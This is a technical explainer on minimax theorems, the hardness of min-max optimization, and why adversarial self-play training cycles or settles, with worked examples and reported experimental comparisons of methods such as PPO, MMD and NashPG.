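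The other result is a proof that training converges to an equilibrium in an idealised game, where both sides' objectives include the penalty for unrealistic traffic and every update is exact. In the implemented version, only the attacker's objective includes that penalty, so the objectives no longer sum to zero. The attacker also chooses from a limited set of paths, using estimates of harm that agree with full simulation on about 80% of pairs. Both players are neural networks whose gradient updates are only approximate.

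## Does the minimax theorem still hold when the policies are neural networks?

The minimax theorems of von Neumann and Sion require that any blend of two strategies is also a strategy, and that the blend does at least as well as the worse of the two against any fixed opponent. If a strategy is a neural network's weights, the first condition is easy to meet, because averaging two networks' weights gives another network. The second condition can fail, because the averaged network may behave unlike either original and do worse than both.

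A tiny network is enough to show this. Suppose a steering policy reads s, the distance a car has drifted from the middle of its lane, and outputs the correction

a₁ · max(0, w₁s) + a₂ · max(0, w₂s).

Network A has w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1. Only the first term is active when s is positive, and only the second when s is negative. The output is s in both cases. Network B is the same network with its two internal units swapped, so w₁ = −1, w₂ = 1, a₁ = −1 and a₂ = 1. It also outputs s. Each weight averages to 0 across the two networks, so the averaged network never corrects the steering.

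If s is the right correction, A and B both earn the highest payoff, but their midpoint doesn't. The best weights therefore don't form a convex set, which violates even Sion's condition of quasi-concavity. Gidel and colleagues also point out that the set of possible weights isn't compact, because weights can grow without limit. A developer can fix the lack of compactness by capping the weights, but the lack of convexity results from the network's structure.

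Averaging the outputs instead of the weights can fail too. If one policy steers the car left around an obstacle and another steers it right, their average output steers it straight into the obstacle. The theorem requires a mixture, in which the car follows one policy or the other at random.

### What a single fixed threat conceals

The squared-distance game from the first section shows what goes wrong in training without mixtures. The cautious side chooses x to make the loss (x − y)² small, and the threat-seeking side chooses y to make it large, with both numbers between 0 and 1. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives this as a trivial example of a min-max problem with no solution.

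If the cautious side commits first, it can hold the loss to 1/4, but if the threat commits first to a fixed y, the cautious side can reduce the loss to 0. No pair of pure choices is therefore an equilibrium. If the threat instead chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected loss is 1/4 + (x − 1/2)², so the cautious side can't get it below 1/4. The cautious side doesn't need to randomize because the loss is convex in x, and its optimal choice is x = 1/2.

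Suppose a developer trains the cautious side against one frozen threat at y = 0. The cautious side learns x = 0, and the training loss falls to 0. Its worst case, at y = 1, is a loss of 1, four times the 0.25 it could have guaranteed by playing x = 0.5. Training against a threat that mixes 0 and 1 in the wrong proportions has a similar effect. If the threat plays 1 nine times out of ten, the best reply is x = 0.9, which gives a training loss of 0.09 and a worst case of 0.81. Loss against a fixed opponent cannot exceed the worst case, and in this game the two are equal only when the threat mixes in the equilibrium proportions.

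### A minimax theorem for networks of limited size

Gidel and colleagues recover a version of the theorem by looking at the networks' behaviour instead of their weights. In many games, the payoff is a complicated function of the weights but depends on behaviour in a simple way. For example, the payoff might be the probability of winning. If a player tosses a coin to decide which of two policies to use for the whole game, its chance of winning is the average of the two policies' chances. The payoff is therefore linear in mixtures of policies, regardless of the networks' internal structure.

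Their proof starts by allowing each player every mixture of networks of a given size. With bounded weights, Sion's theorem applies to these mixtures and the enlarged game has a value. The optimal mixtures might involve a great many networks, so Gidel and colleagues next show that a finite number suffices to come within ε of the value. If both players' networks have p weights, each player needs at most

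(4D²p / ε²) · ln(6RL / ε²)

networks. D is the largest change in payoff that the player can cause by changing its own weights, R is a cap on the size of the weights, and L limits how fast the payoff changes with them.

The last step packs the mixture into one larger network. This network can average the outputs of K networks by placing them side by side and weighting each output by 1/K in the final layer. The two steering networks, joined this way, still output s. To imitate a random choice among K networks, the larger network can take a random number as an input, divide that number's range into K parts, and use a different sub-network for each part. In both cases, the size of the larger network grows roughly in proportion to K.

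The resulting theorem shows that some pair of networks with p weights each is close to an equilibrium, provided that any challenger is a much smaller network. The margin of error is ε plus a term that shrinks as the cap on the weights rises. The permitted size of the challenger grows roughly as ε√p. For a policy with 100 million weights and ε = 0.1, on a payoff that runs from 0 to 1, the theorem covers challengers with about 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 weights, ignoring a constant and a logarithm.

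The bound on the number of networks in the mixture is just as loose. For networks with a million weights and the same margin, it exceeds 400 million even before the logarithm is included. Gidel and colleagues expect the true number to be small in practice, and in the squared-distance game the threat needs to mix only two choices. But the theorem guarantees a minimum payoff only against opponents of the permitted capacity. It doesn't cover a larger network or a person with an unusual idea, and such opponents have beaten strong policies.

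The theorem also requires the payoff to be linear in each side's behaviour and each network's random input to be a single number. Gidel and colleagues think extending it to more random inputs is possible but very challenging. More importantly, they prove only that a good pair of networks exists, so training may not find it.

They did try training on a small case, the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide equal armies among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. They used three battlefields, a smoothed payoff, and networks with four hidden layers of 16 units. Averaged over 40 runs, an approximate best response gained less from the trained player as training went on. The networks learned to avoid even splits and all-out attacks on one battlefield, both of which lose to an opponent that concentrates on two. The networks had 16 random inputs, more than the theorem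 allows, so its conditions may be stricter than necessary. However, a game with three battlefields is very far from a realistic task.

Other researchers study when training succeeds in such games. They say a game has hidden convexity when the payoff is convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's, but does not have this structure in the weights. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) calls weights that solve the hidden game von Neumann solutions. It explains that good convergence in the outputs does not automatically carry over to the weights, and that any guarantee has to depend on where training starts.

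The averaged steering network is an extreme example. When all four weights are 0, a small change to any one of them leaves the output at 0. The gradient is therefore 0, and ordinary gradient training never leaves that point, even if the game is simple in terms of steering. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) describes partial failures, where small changes to the weights can't produce some changes in behaviour. Convergence can then slow down exponentially, and the theoretical bounds can become too loose to guarantee anything.

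### Randomizing once or at every step

In the limited-capacity theorem, a player using a mixture randomly picks a whole policy before play begins, whereas most trained policies sample a new action at every step. By Kuhn's theorem, from the first section, the two are equivalent if each player has perfect recall, meaning it remembers everything it has observed and done. Nearly the entire game-theoretic literature assumes perfect recall, according to *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025), but a neural network with little or no memory may not have it.

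*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, when she has forgotten her first choice. She can shoot properly only if the two choices match, and the goalkeeper then has to guess the side.

A goal counts as 1 and anything else as 0. If the shooter randomizes separately at each decision, her best guarantee comes from two fair coin tosses. Both land on left a quarter of the time and on right a quarter of the time, so she scores with probability 1/4 whichever way the goalkeeper dives. If the goalkeeper has to commit first, his best choice is to dive left or right with equal probability, and the shooter can then choose left twice and score half the time. There is no equilibrium because the shooter can guarantee only 1/4, while the goalkeeper cannot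 hold her below 1/2. With the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues use, the two values are 0 and 1. The gap disappears if the shooter can toss one coin in advance and stick to the result, because she then scores with probability 1/2 against any dive.

A network that receives only the current observation is in the shooter's position whenever that observation omits information it needs about its own earlier choices. This does no harm in Shapley's games, because both players see the full state. In other games, a developer can give the policy a memory, or a random input that stays the same for the whole episode. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, uses such a random input. It bases its actions on an opening plan drawn at random from the play of human experts. Gidel and colleagues treat games between such policies as an example of what their framework covers.

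Tewolde and colleagues also prove a result that holds for any family of strategies in a two-player zero-sum game, including networks of a fixed design. If the gap between the floor and the ceiling is at most ε, there is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching. Conversely, if such a pair exists, the gap is at most 2ε. Two networks can therefore be in equilibrium exactly when the order of choice doesn't matter. For players with imperfect recall, even deciding whether the gap is zero or at least ε is harder than the NP-complete problems, on standard assumptions.

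### When the threat is an unknown environment

Sometimes the threat is that the developer does not know exactly how the environment behaves, as with the simulator errors that Pinto and colleagues represented as an opponent's pushes. A robust Markov decision process describes this case. The agent moves through a series of states, and the developer knows only that the true probabilities of moving from one state to another lie within a given set. The policy should perform as well as possible under the worst probabilities in that set.

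*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that Sion's theorem does not apply directly here, because the agent's total reward is generally not both quasi-concave in the policy and quasi-convex in the transition probabilities. The order of choice still makes no difference if the set of allowed transition probabilities is convex and compact and splits by state, meaning that the probabilities in one state do not restrict those in another.

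The proof resembles Shapley's method. Once the value of every future state is fixed, the payoff in the current state is linear in the agent's action probabilities and linear in the transition probabilities. Sion's theorem therefore applies within each state, and because the states are independent, their solutions combine into one.

Real uncertainty often doesn't split in this way. The friction of a floor, for example, is much the same wherever the robot stands. Suppose a robot has two attempts to climb a slippery slope. Before the first attempt, it chooses wheels of type A or B and cannot change them later. Type A slips on each attempt with probability p and type B with probability 1 − p, where p depends on the slope's surface, which nobody has measured. The robot fails only if it slips twice, so it succeeds with probability 1 − p² with type A and 1 − (1 − p)² with type B.

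If the robot has to choose without knowing p, its best policy is to toss a fair coin, which guarantees success with probability 1/2. The worst surfaces for this policy are p = 0 and p = 1. If the robot knows p before choosing, the worst surface is p = 1/2, where it succeeds with probability 3/4. A developer who found the best policy for each surface separately and reported the lowest score would promise 3/4, but a robot that can't identify the surface can guarantee only 1/2.

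The gap arises because the same p governs both attempts. If the slipping probability could differ from state to state, the worst case would make every second attempt fail, and both orders would give 1/2. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) constructs a gap in the same way, with one parameter shared between states and a return that is strictly concave in it. A developer can restore the minimax property by treating the probability as if it varied independently in each state, but the policy must then prepare for combinations of probabilities that no real surface produces.

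The two orders still give the same value for some sets with shared parameters, such as the one in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), where a number of common factors determine all the transition probabilities. But Grand-Clément shows that for general sets, even computing the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

The set also has to be convex, or a policy without memory can do worse than one with it. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Without memory, the best it can do is choose at random every time. With memory, it can choose at random once, see the result, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed totals are about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it. If the environment could also lie anywhere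 between the two extremes, memory would no longer help, because in the worst case both actions would succeed half the time and there would be nothing to learn.

### How hard is it to find even a local solution?

Because a full solution may not exist, theorists usually look for a local one, where neither side can gain more than ε by a small change to its own choice. The weakest version is an approximate stationary point, which requires only that neither side can improve noticeably by taking a small step along its gradient. In the squared-distance game, every pair with x = y meets this condition because both derivatives are 0 there. This includes x = y = 0, where the threat can raise the loss from 0 to 1 by moving to the other end.

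Daskalakis and colleagues proved that deciding whether a full solution exists, even an approximate one, is NP-hard. Local solutions always exist if the permitted changes are small enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it. In the standard example, a rule for stepping forwards and backwards defines an enormous network of one-way paths, and the task is to find a place where a path begins or ends, other than the starting point already given. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game that need not be zero-sum is equally hard. Computer scientists widely believe that no algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

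Minimizing a single loss is much easier. Gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum of a smooth function in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, even if the function is not convex, because each step lowers the loss and the loss can't fall forever. When one side descends and the other ascends, no quantity is guaranteed to keep falling.

The proof by Daskalakis and colleagues relied on joint constraints, where one side's choice limits what the other may choose, and left open the important case without them. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) later showed that joint constraints make the problem PPAD-hard even when the payoff is linear in each side's choice, a case that is easy without them. Two policies in training have no joint constraints, since the weights of one don't limit the weights of the other.

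*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) settled the open case by proving that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each variable can range independently between 0 and 1. Hardness proofs for equilibria usually make one player imitate another, which is difficult in a zero-sum game because, if the imitator gains by matching, the player being imitated gains by avoiding a match. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore built a payoff in which imitation may fail, and combined two hard problems so that every local solution gives a solution to at least one of them.

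That result depends on the unproven assumption that PPAD problems are hard. In May 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved a bound without that assumption in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*. The bound applies to every algorithm that learns about the payoff by querying its value and gradient at chosen points, as gradient training does. In the worst case, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, even if the required precision is modest and the algorithm has unlimited computing time between queries.

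The problem is hard even when the payoffs are simpler than those in these proofs. In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that it is PPAD-hard for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reached a similar result at the same time, and also showed that a zero-sum contest between two teams of two players is as hard to solve as a general game. That paper leaves open whether a coarser approximation is easier to find.

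Having few variables doesn't make the problem easy either. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) studied games in which each side chooses a single number between 0 and 1. Any deterministic algorithm may need on the order of 1/√ε queries to the payoff function to reach precision ε, so a hundredfold gain in precision takes about ten times as many queries. For a convex-concave payoff, the number of queries grows only with the number of digits of precision. They also proved that the problem is hard for CLS, a class inside PPAD that is likewise not known to be solvable in polynomial time.

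These are all worst-case results, and they leave open whether the games that robots or poker programs play are this hard. The hardness also requires the payoff to be nonconvex for the cautious policy and nonconcave for the threat. If it is concave for the threat, known algorithms find a local solution in a number of steps polynomial in the number of variables and 1/ε. A developer can arrange this by listing a finite set of attacks and letting the threat choose only their probabilities, because the expected loss is then linear, and therefore concave, in those probabilities. The solution is still only local, and it covers only the attacks on the list.

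For the general problem, *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) gives an algorithm that eventually converges to true local solutions of a certain well-behaved kind. It combines gradient steps with direct comparisons of the payoff, which detect when the threat could still do better nearby. In the squared-distance game, such a comparison would reject the false solutions with x = y, since any move by the threat raises the loss there. Eventual convergence is compatible with the hardness results, which limit how quickly any method can succeed.

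## Why does self-play go round in cycles, and what makes it settle?

An equilibrium can exist without two learning policies ever reaching it. In self-play, a policy trains against itself, its past versions or other policies that are learning alongside it. Suppose each new policy in rock-paper-scissors trains until it is a best response to the latest one. If the first policy always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each policy wins every game against its predecessor, so the training scores look excellent, but it loses every game to its successor. No policy ever plays the equilibrium strategy, which is to play each move a third of the time.

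### The arithmetic of a cycle

Learning in small steps doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the cautious side chooses a number x to make the loss xy small, and the threat-seeking side chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both sides take a gradient step of size η at the same time, then

new x = x − ηy and new y = y + ηx.

The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

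With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the pair's distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005. The pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and after 100 steps it is 1.64 times as far away as it was at the start. With steps a tenth of the size, the pair needs about 1,000 updates to circle the equilibrium as many times, and the distance still grows by about 5%.

Taking turns helps a little. If the threat responds to the new x instead of the old one, x² + y² − ηxy never changes, so the pair stays on a closed curve around the equilibrium. But the method of Pinto and colleagues makes many updates before switching sides. While y is frozen, the gradient for x is constant, so N steps of size 0.1 have the same effect as one step of size 0.1N. With more than 20 steps per turn, the pair moves outwards without limit.

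The inspection game from the first section has the same structure. If the agent proceeds with probability 1/7 + a and the attacker attacks with probability 2/7 + b, the agent's expected payoff is exactly 2/7 − 7ab. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far the players can stray but doesn't stop the cycling. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's action probabilities along the gradient of expected reward. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), the learning rules behind these methods are known to cycle both in one-shot games and in longer games with hidden information.

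### Why the average can converge when the latest strategy does not

When the two sides take turns in the xy game, each update adds ηx to y. Over T updates, the total change in y is therefore ηT times the average x, or

average x = (last y − first y) / (ηT).

Since y stays bounded, the average x shrinks towards 0 in proportion to 1/T, and so does the average y. The average of all the pairs therefore approaches the equilibrium, even though the latest pair never gets closer to it.

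This holds more generally for players with low regret. A player's regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned, in hindsight, than the player did. Suppose the cautious player earned c per round on average, and neither player's average regret exceeds ε. No fixed cautious strategy would have earned more than c + ε per round against the threats that were played. Expected payoff is linear in the probabilities, so the same limit applies against the average threat. The same argument, applied to the threat-seeking player's regret, shows that the average cautious strategy guarantees at least c − ε. The value of the game lies between these two limits, so neither average strategy falls short of it by more than 2ε.

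Averaging is difficult with neural networks, though. Averaging the weights can produce a network that behaves like none of the originals, as with the two steering networks in the previous section. In a game with many moves, the correct average is a policy that picks one past version at random before play and uses it until the end. A developer can store every past network, or train another network to imitate the mixture, which takes more computation and introduces new errors. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) call it impractical to maintain a separate average for every situation a network might face.

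### Learning from past opponents

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, computes a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies, adds it to the history and repeats. The average converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but slowly. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) reports running exact versions of several algorithms for 512 rounds on a form of noughts and crosses with hidden moves. Fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.29, compared with 0.016 for a basic regret-minimising method. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) trains one network to learn the best response by reinforcement learning and another to imitate the average.

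Double oracle keeps a list of policies for each player. It plays every policy against every opposing one, enters the average results in a table and solves the table for an equilibrium mixture. It then trains a best response to that mixture, adds it to the list and starts again. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list starts with rock, the first addition is paper. The best mixture of rock and paper is pure paper, so the next addition is scissors, and the table of all three moves gives the equilibrium. Policy space response oracles (PSRO) adapts double oracle to neural networks. Each round requires a complete reinforcement learning run, and in the worst case the list must include every pure strategy.

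Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) tracks regret separately at each point where a player must decide. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated regret, ignoring negative amounts. For example, a player who loses with rock against paper would have earned 1 more with paper and 2 more with scissors, so next time it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. CFR weights the regrets so that keeping them low at each decision keeps regret low over the whole game, and the average strategy therefore approaches an equilibrium. CFR is difficult to use with neural networks because an algorithm learning from sampled games must give rare events very large weights, which makes the training signal noisy. ESCHER, a neural version of CFR, avoids these weights, but it has to explore by choosing actions uniformly at random, so it may rarely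 visit the situations that matter.

### Pulling the policy towards a reference

A more recent approach makes the latest policy itself settle down. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) chooses each new policy π to maximise

(expected value of π's action) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, current policy).

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The middle term pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, often one that chooses uniformly at random, and the weight α sets the strength of the pull. The last term keeps each update small.

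The xy game shows why this helps. Suppose each side has a penalty of α/2 times its squared distance from a reference point. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, each simultaneous step multiplies the distance from the resting point by about 0.985, so 100 steps reduce it to 22% of its starting value. But the penalty also moves the resting point away from the original equilibrium, by α/√(1 + α²) times the reference point's distance from that equilibrium, or about 20% of that distance.

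In the inspection game, a uniform reference and α = 0.2 would lead the agent to proceed 12.4% of the time instead of 14.3%, which lowers its guaranteed value from 0.29 to 0.25. The resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which better actions are likelier but every action keeps some probability. The bias disappears if the reference is already an equilibrium. In tests by Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, MMD reached an exploitability of 0.0000 in rock-paper-scissors, where the uniform strategy is optimal, but stopped at 0.12 and 0.14 in two randomly generated games. (Savcı adds the two players' possible gains. Plain gradient self-play scored 1.999 in rock-paper-scissors, where the worst possible score is 2.)

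The developer can remove the bias by gradually reducing α or by moving the reference. In the xy example, once the policies have settled, the developer can make their resting point the new reference and train again. The remaining distance falls to 20% of its original value after one round, 4% after two and 0.8% after three. Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the algorithm behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, resets its reference this way, although it puts the penalty into the rewards.

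With a moving reference, a strong pull slows training but doesn't make the result less accurate. At α = 1, each round in the xy game would leave 71% of the distance to equilibrium, so training would need more rounds. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, saw the same pattern in two small poker games. When the pull was too weak, noise disrupted training for every method. A strong pull left MMD further from equilibrium but only slowed the methods with a moving reference.

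Yu and colleagues also proved that repeated resets bring the policies strictly closer to an equilibrium every round, and that the policies converge to one. The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every complete plan of play a positive probability and that each round runs until it converges. It measures distance between mixtures of complete plans. NashPG, their neural version, stops each round early and measures distance one decision at a time, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee for R-NaD likewise applies to an idealised version. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes the strong results of such methods in Stratego as surprising, because the proofs don't cover policies that choose action by action.

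### Do the specialised methods beat plain policy gradients?

For about a decade, researchers built neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR on the assumption that ordinary policy-gradient methods fail in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that badly chosen settings had caused much of that failure. MMD maximises reward, regularises the policy and limits each update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard general-purpose algorithm, does the same three things. Its usual entropy bonus rewards randomness, which pulls the policy towards the uniform one.

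To test this idea, they wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five games. One is liar's dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice. The other four are two versions each of noughts and crosses and the connection game Hex, all played on a 3-by-3 board with the opponent's moves hidden. In the "abrupt" version of each, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn.

They compared seven algorithms: NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER, R-NaD and three generic policy-gradient methods, MMD, PPO and its relative PPG. For each pairing of algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the best five settings for each pairing with ten new seeds each, which added 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole study took over 345,000 processor-hours.

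The three generic methods reached the lowest exploitability overall, with roughly equal results. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. On this scale, a policy with an exploitability of 1 loses every game to a best response. MMD reached about 0.14 in phantom noughts and crosses and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex, where half of PSRO's settings scored 1 and only about a tenth scored below 0.75. PSRO did worse when given longer to train each best response.

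Direct matches gave a similar ranking. The table shows MMD's average score per game, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. MMD's matches against PPO and PPG were nearly even, with average scores within 0.03 of zero.

| Game | Decision points (millions) | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 15.7 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
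| Abrupt dark Hex | 27.3 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom noughts and crosses | 6.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt phantom noughts and crosses | 23.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

These results don't show that naive self-play works, because they depended heavily on the weight given to the entropy bonus. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set it to 0.01 or less by default. Earlier studies may therefore have tested PPO with too little regularisation to stop the cycling.

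The results call for caution, partly because four of the five games are similar and the study tested only one algorithm from each specialised family. For fictitious play and double oracle, it used the original neural versions, NFSP and PSRO, which have many newer variants. All the algorithms still seemed to be improving at 10 million steps, so a longer test could change the ranking. One of the researchers, Samuel Sokota, also helped invent MMD. The team acknowledged that readers should scrutinise how it tuned methods it expected to lose, and it published all its runs. The study is strong evidence that PPO with enough randomness is a serious baseline, but an exploitability of 0.14 or 0.20 is still far from an equilibrium.

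*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that VRPO, a modified policy-gradient method, had over 15% lower exploitability than PPO, MMD and PPG on mid-sized games while using about 5% more computation.

### When does a moving reference help?

NashPG is PPO with a reference that resets periodically, a change of about 20 lines of code. Yu and colleagues tested it on seven games, running 25 rounds of 10,000 updates on all except Kuhn poker, the smallest. It usually ended with lower exploitability than MMD, though the difference was unclear in Kuhn poker. In direct matches at no-limit hold'em, it won 0.111 per game from MMD (standard deviation 0.023). Its advantages over MMD in liar's dice (0.008) and Battleship (0.004) were too small to distinguish from chance.

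Yu and colleagues also investigated why R-NaD performed poorly in Rudolph and colleagues' experiments even though it updates its reference policy. They changed only its unusual update rule, replacing it with PPO's. This closed most of the gap to NashPG in larger games but could make R-NaD worse in the smallest ones. R-NaD's weakness in large games therefore seems to come mainly from its update rule.

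After each update, Maidment and colleagues move the reference network's weights a small fraction of the way towards the current policy's weights. The reference is therefore an average of successive versions of one network. These versions are usually much more alike than the two steering networks, so averaging their weights is less risky.

A uniform reference works especially poorly in games where most actions are bad, because it keeps pulling the policy towards all the bad ones. To test this, Maidment and colleagues added an option to forfeit, which is always worse than playing on, to three small games. In a harder version, a player had to walk across a grid to the square for its chosen action and forfeited if it didn't arrive in time. They averaged results over 24 runs for each game and measured both the averaged reference network and the latest policy.

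| Exploitability | Better of two uniform-reference methods | Moving reference: latest policy | Moving reference: averaged network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| … with a forfeit option | 0.338 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| … with walking | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel (a bidding card game) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| … with a forfeit option | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
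| … with walking | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

In the original rock-paper-scissors game, the differences were not statistically significant. The moving reference helped once bad options were available, and helped most in absolute terms when most sequences of moves ended in a forfeit. It also did better in the three versions of Kuhn poker, but by smaller amounts.

Savcı tested two moving references, a running average and R-NaD's periodic snapshot, on four board games with no hidden information. The table shows how often a newly trained opponent beat each finished policy, so lower is better.

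| Game | Running average | Snapshot | Fixed reference | Naive self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Othello | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Animal Shogi | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Hex, 11 × 11 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, naive self-play was the hardest to beat. It also won 59% of its direct games against the running-average policy and 67% against the snapshot policy. Savcı argues that naive self-play doesn't cycle in this game, so regularisation only holds the policy back. The new opponent's win rate against the naive policy did fall steadily during training, from 52% to 28%. In Hex, no method learned to play well enough for a meaningful comparison.

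The explanation is plausible but rests on few games. In Connect Four, the win rate against the naive policy stayed high, between 0.79 and 0.90, which is consistent with cycling but also with slow learning. The opponents in these tests trained for only 400 updates, so they may have missed some weaknesses.

A reference can also fall too far behind and pull the policy back toward old mistakes. In another game, Savcı tested four strengths of pull and counted the runs in which the finished policy lost on average to a new opponent. There were none when the snapshot was replaced every 100 updates, but 25% of runs failed this way when it was replaced every 200 updates, and 55% when it was replaced every 800. A running average failed in the same way if it moved too slowly. Yu and colleagues kept each reference for 10,000 updates without seeing training diverge, so the safe interval must depend on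 the game, the size of the updates and the strength of the pull.

### Instability in a one-dimensional control problem

The robots of Pinto and colleagues are too complicated to analyze exactly, so *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) studies the same training method in linear-quadratic control. In this standard engineering model, the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and the cost is quadratic. Every point where both players' gradients are zero is an equilibrium, so training can't get stuck at the false solutions described in the previous section.

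In their example, a single number s measures how far a system is from its target. Without control, s grows 2.7-fold at every step. The controller applies a force −Ks and the adversary applies −Ls, which gives

next s = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L) · s.

The system is stable if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. The cost at each step is s² plus the square of the controller's force, minus 2.07 times the square of the adversary's force. The last term penalizes the adversary for using force. The equilibrium is at about K = −5.5 and L = 0.88, where the factor is 0.36.

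Suppose training starts with K = −4.6 and no adversary. The factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. The developer then freezes the controller and trains the adversary. As L rises towards 2.47, the factor approaches 1 and the total cost grows without limit, because the penalty for pushing is too small to stop the adversary. The adversary therefore has no best response, and training it makes the system unstable even with tiny steps.

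A better initial controller isn't enough. With K = −6.6, the adversary has a best response, at L = −2.56, and training finds it. But when the developer freezes that adversary and trains the controller, the system becomes unstable again. The frozen adversary pushes in proportion to s, and the penalty for each push is subtracted from the controller's cost. As K rises towards −2.92, these penalties come to outweigh all the other costs, so the controller learns to let s grow, which lowers its total cost without limit.

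Zhang and colleagues proved that training converges to the equilibrium under a different schedule, in which the adversary trains all the way to its best response before each small controller step. This means the controller can't exploit an outdated opponent. The controller must start out robustly stabilising, which roughly means that it keeps the system stable even against its worst-case adversary, and training then preserves this property. The error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of controller steps. The theorem assumes exact gradients and covers only linear-quadratic problems.

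In simulations, simpler schedules, including simultaneous updates, usually converged from such a start too, though some schedules with several adversary steps per turn still failed. To find a suitable start, Zhang and colleagues adjust a stable controller until the system no longer amplifies disturbances beyond a set limit. After this adjustment to the K = −4.6 controller, even alternating single steps converged quickly.

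*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* describes how an adversary that is too strong can make the final policy less robust in systems that are hard to stabilise, where a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. The 550,000 steps of solo practice that Pan and colleagues gave their driver are an informal precaution against this, but they did not check whether the driver could withstand a worst-case adversary before introducing the adversary.

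## How easily can policies trained by self-play be beaten?

Researchers can't tell from training scores whether self-play has reached an equilibrium, so they attack the finished policy by freezing it and training a new opponent to beat it, as Pinto and colleagues did with their robots. Researchers call the frozen policy the victim and the new opponent the attacker or adversarial policy.

The attacker's result gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because a perfect opponent would do at least as well. For example, if two Go players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is a 50% chance of winning. A victim that wins 3% of its games against some attacker has an exploitability of at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

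A failed attack proves little, because a different method might have worked. *Approximate exploitability* trains opponents with reinforcement learning and tree search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations where a policy fails and doesn't train an opponent. In an even game, an attacker that wins less than half the time also gives no useful bound on how beatable the victim is, because a copy of the victim would win half.

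Nobody expects a policy to play a game like Go perfectly, so it isn't surprising that some opponent can beat it. An attack is interesting when the attacker took far less compute to train than the victim, or when it loses to players the victim would easily beat.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

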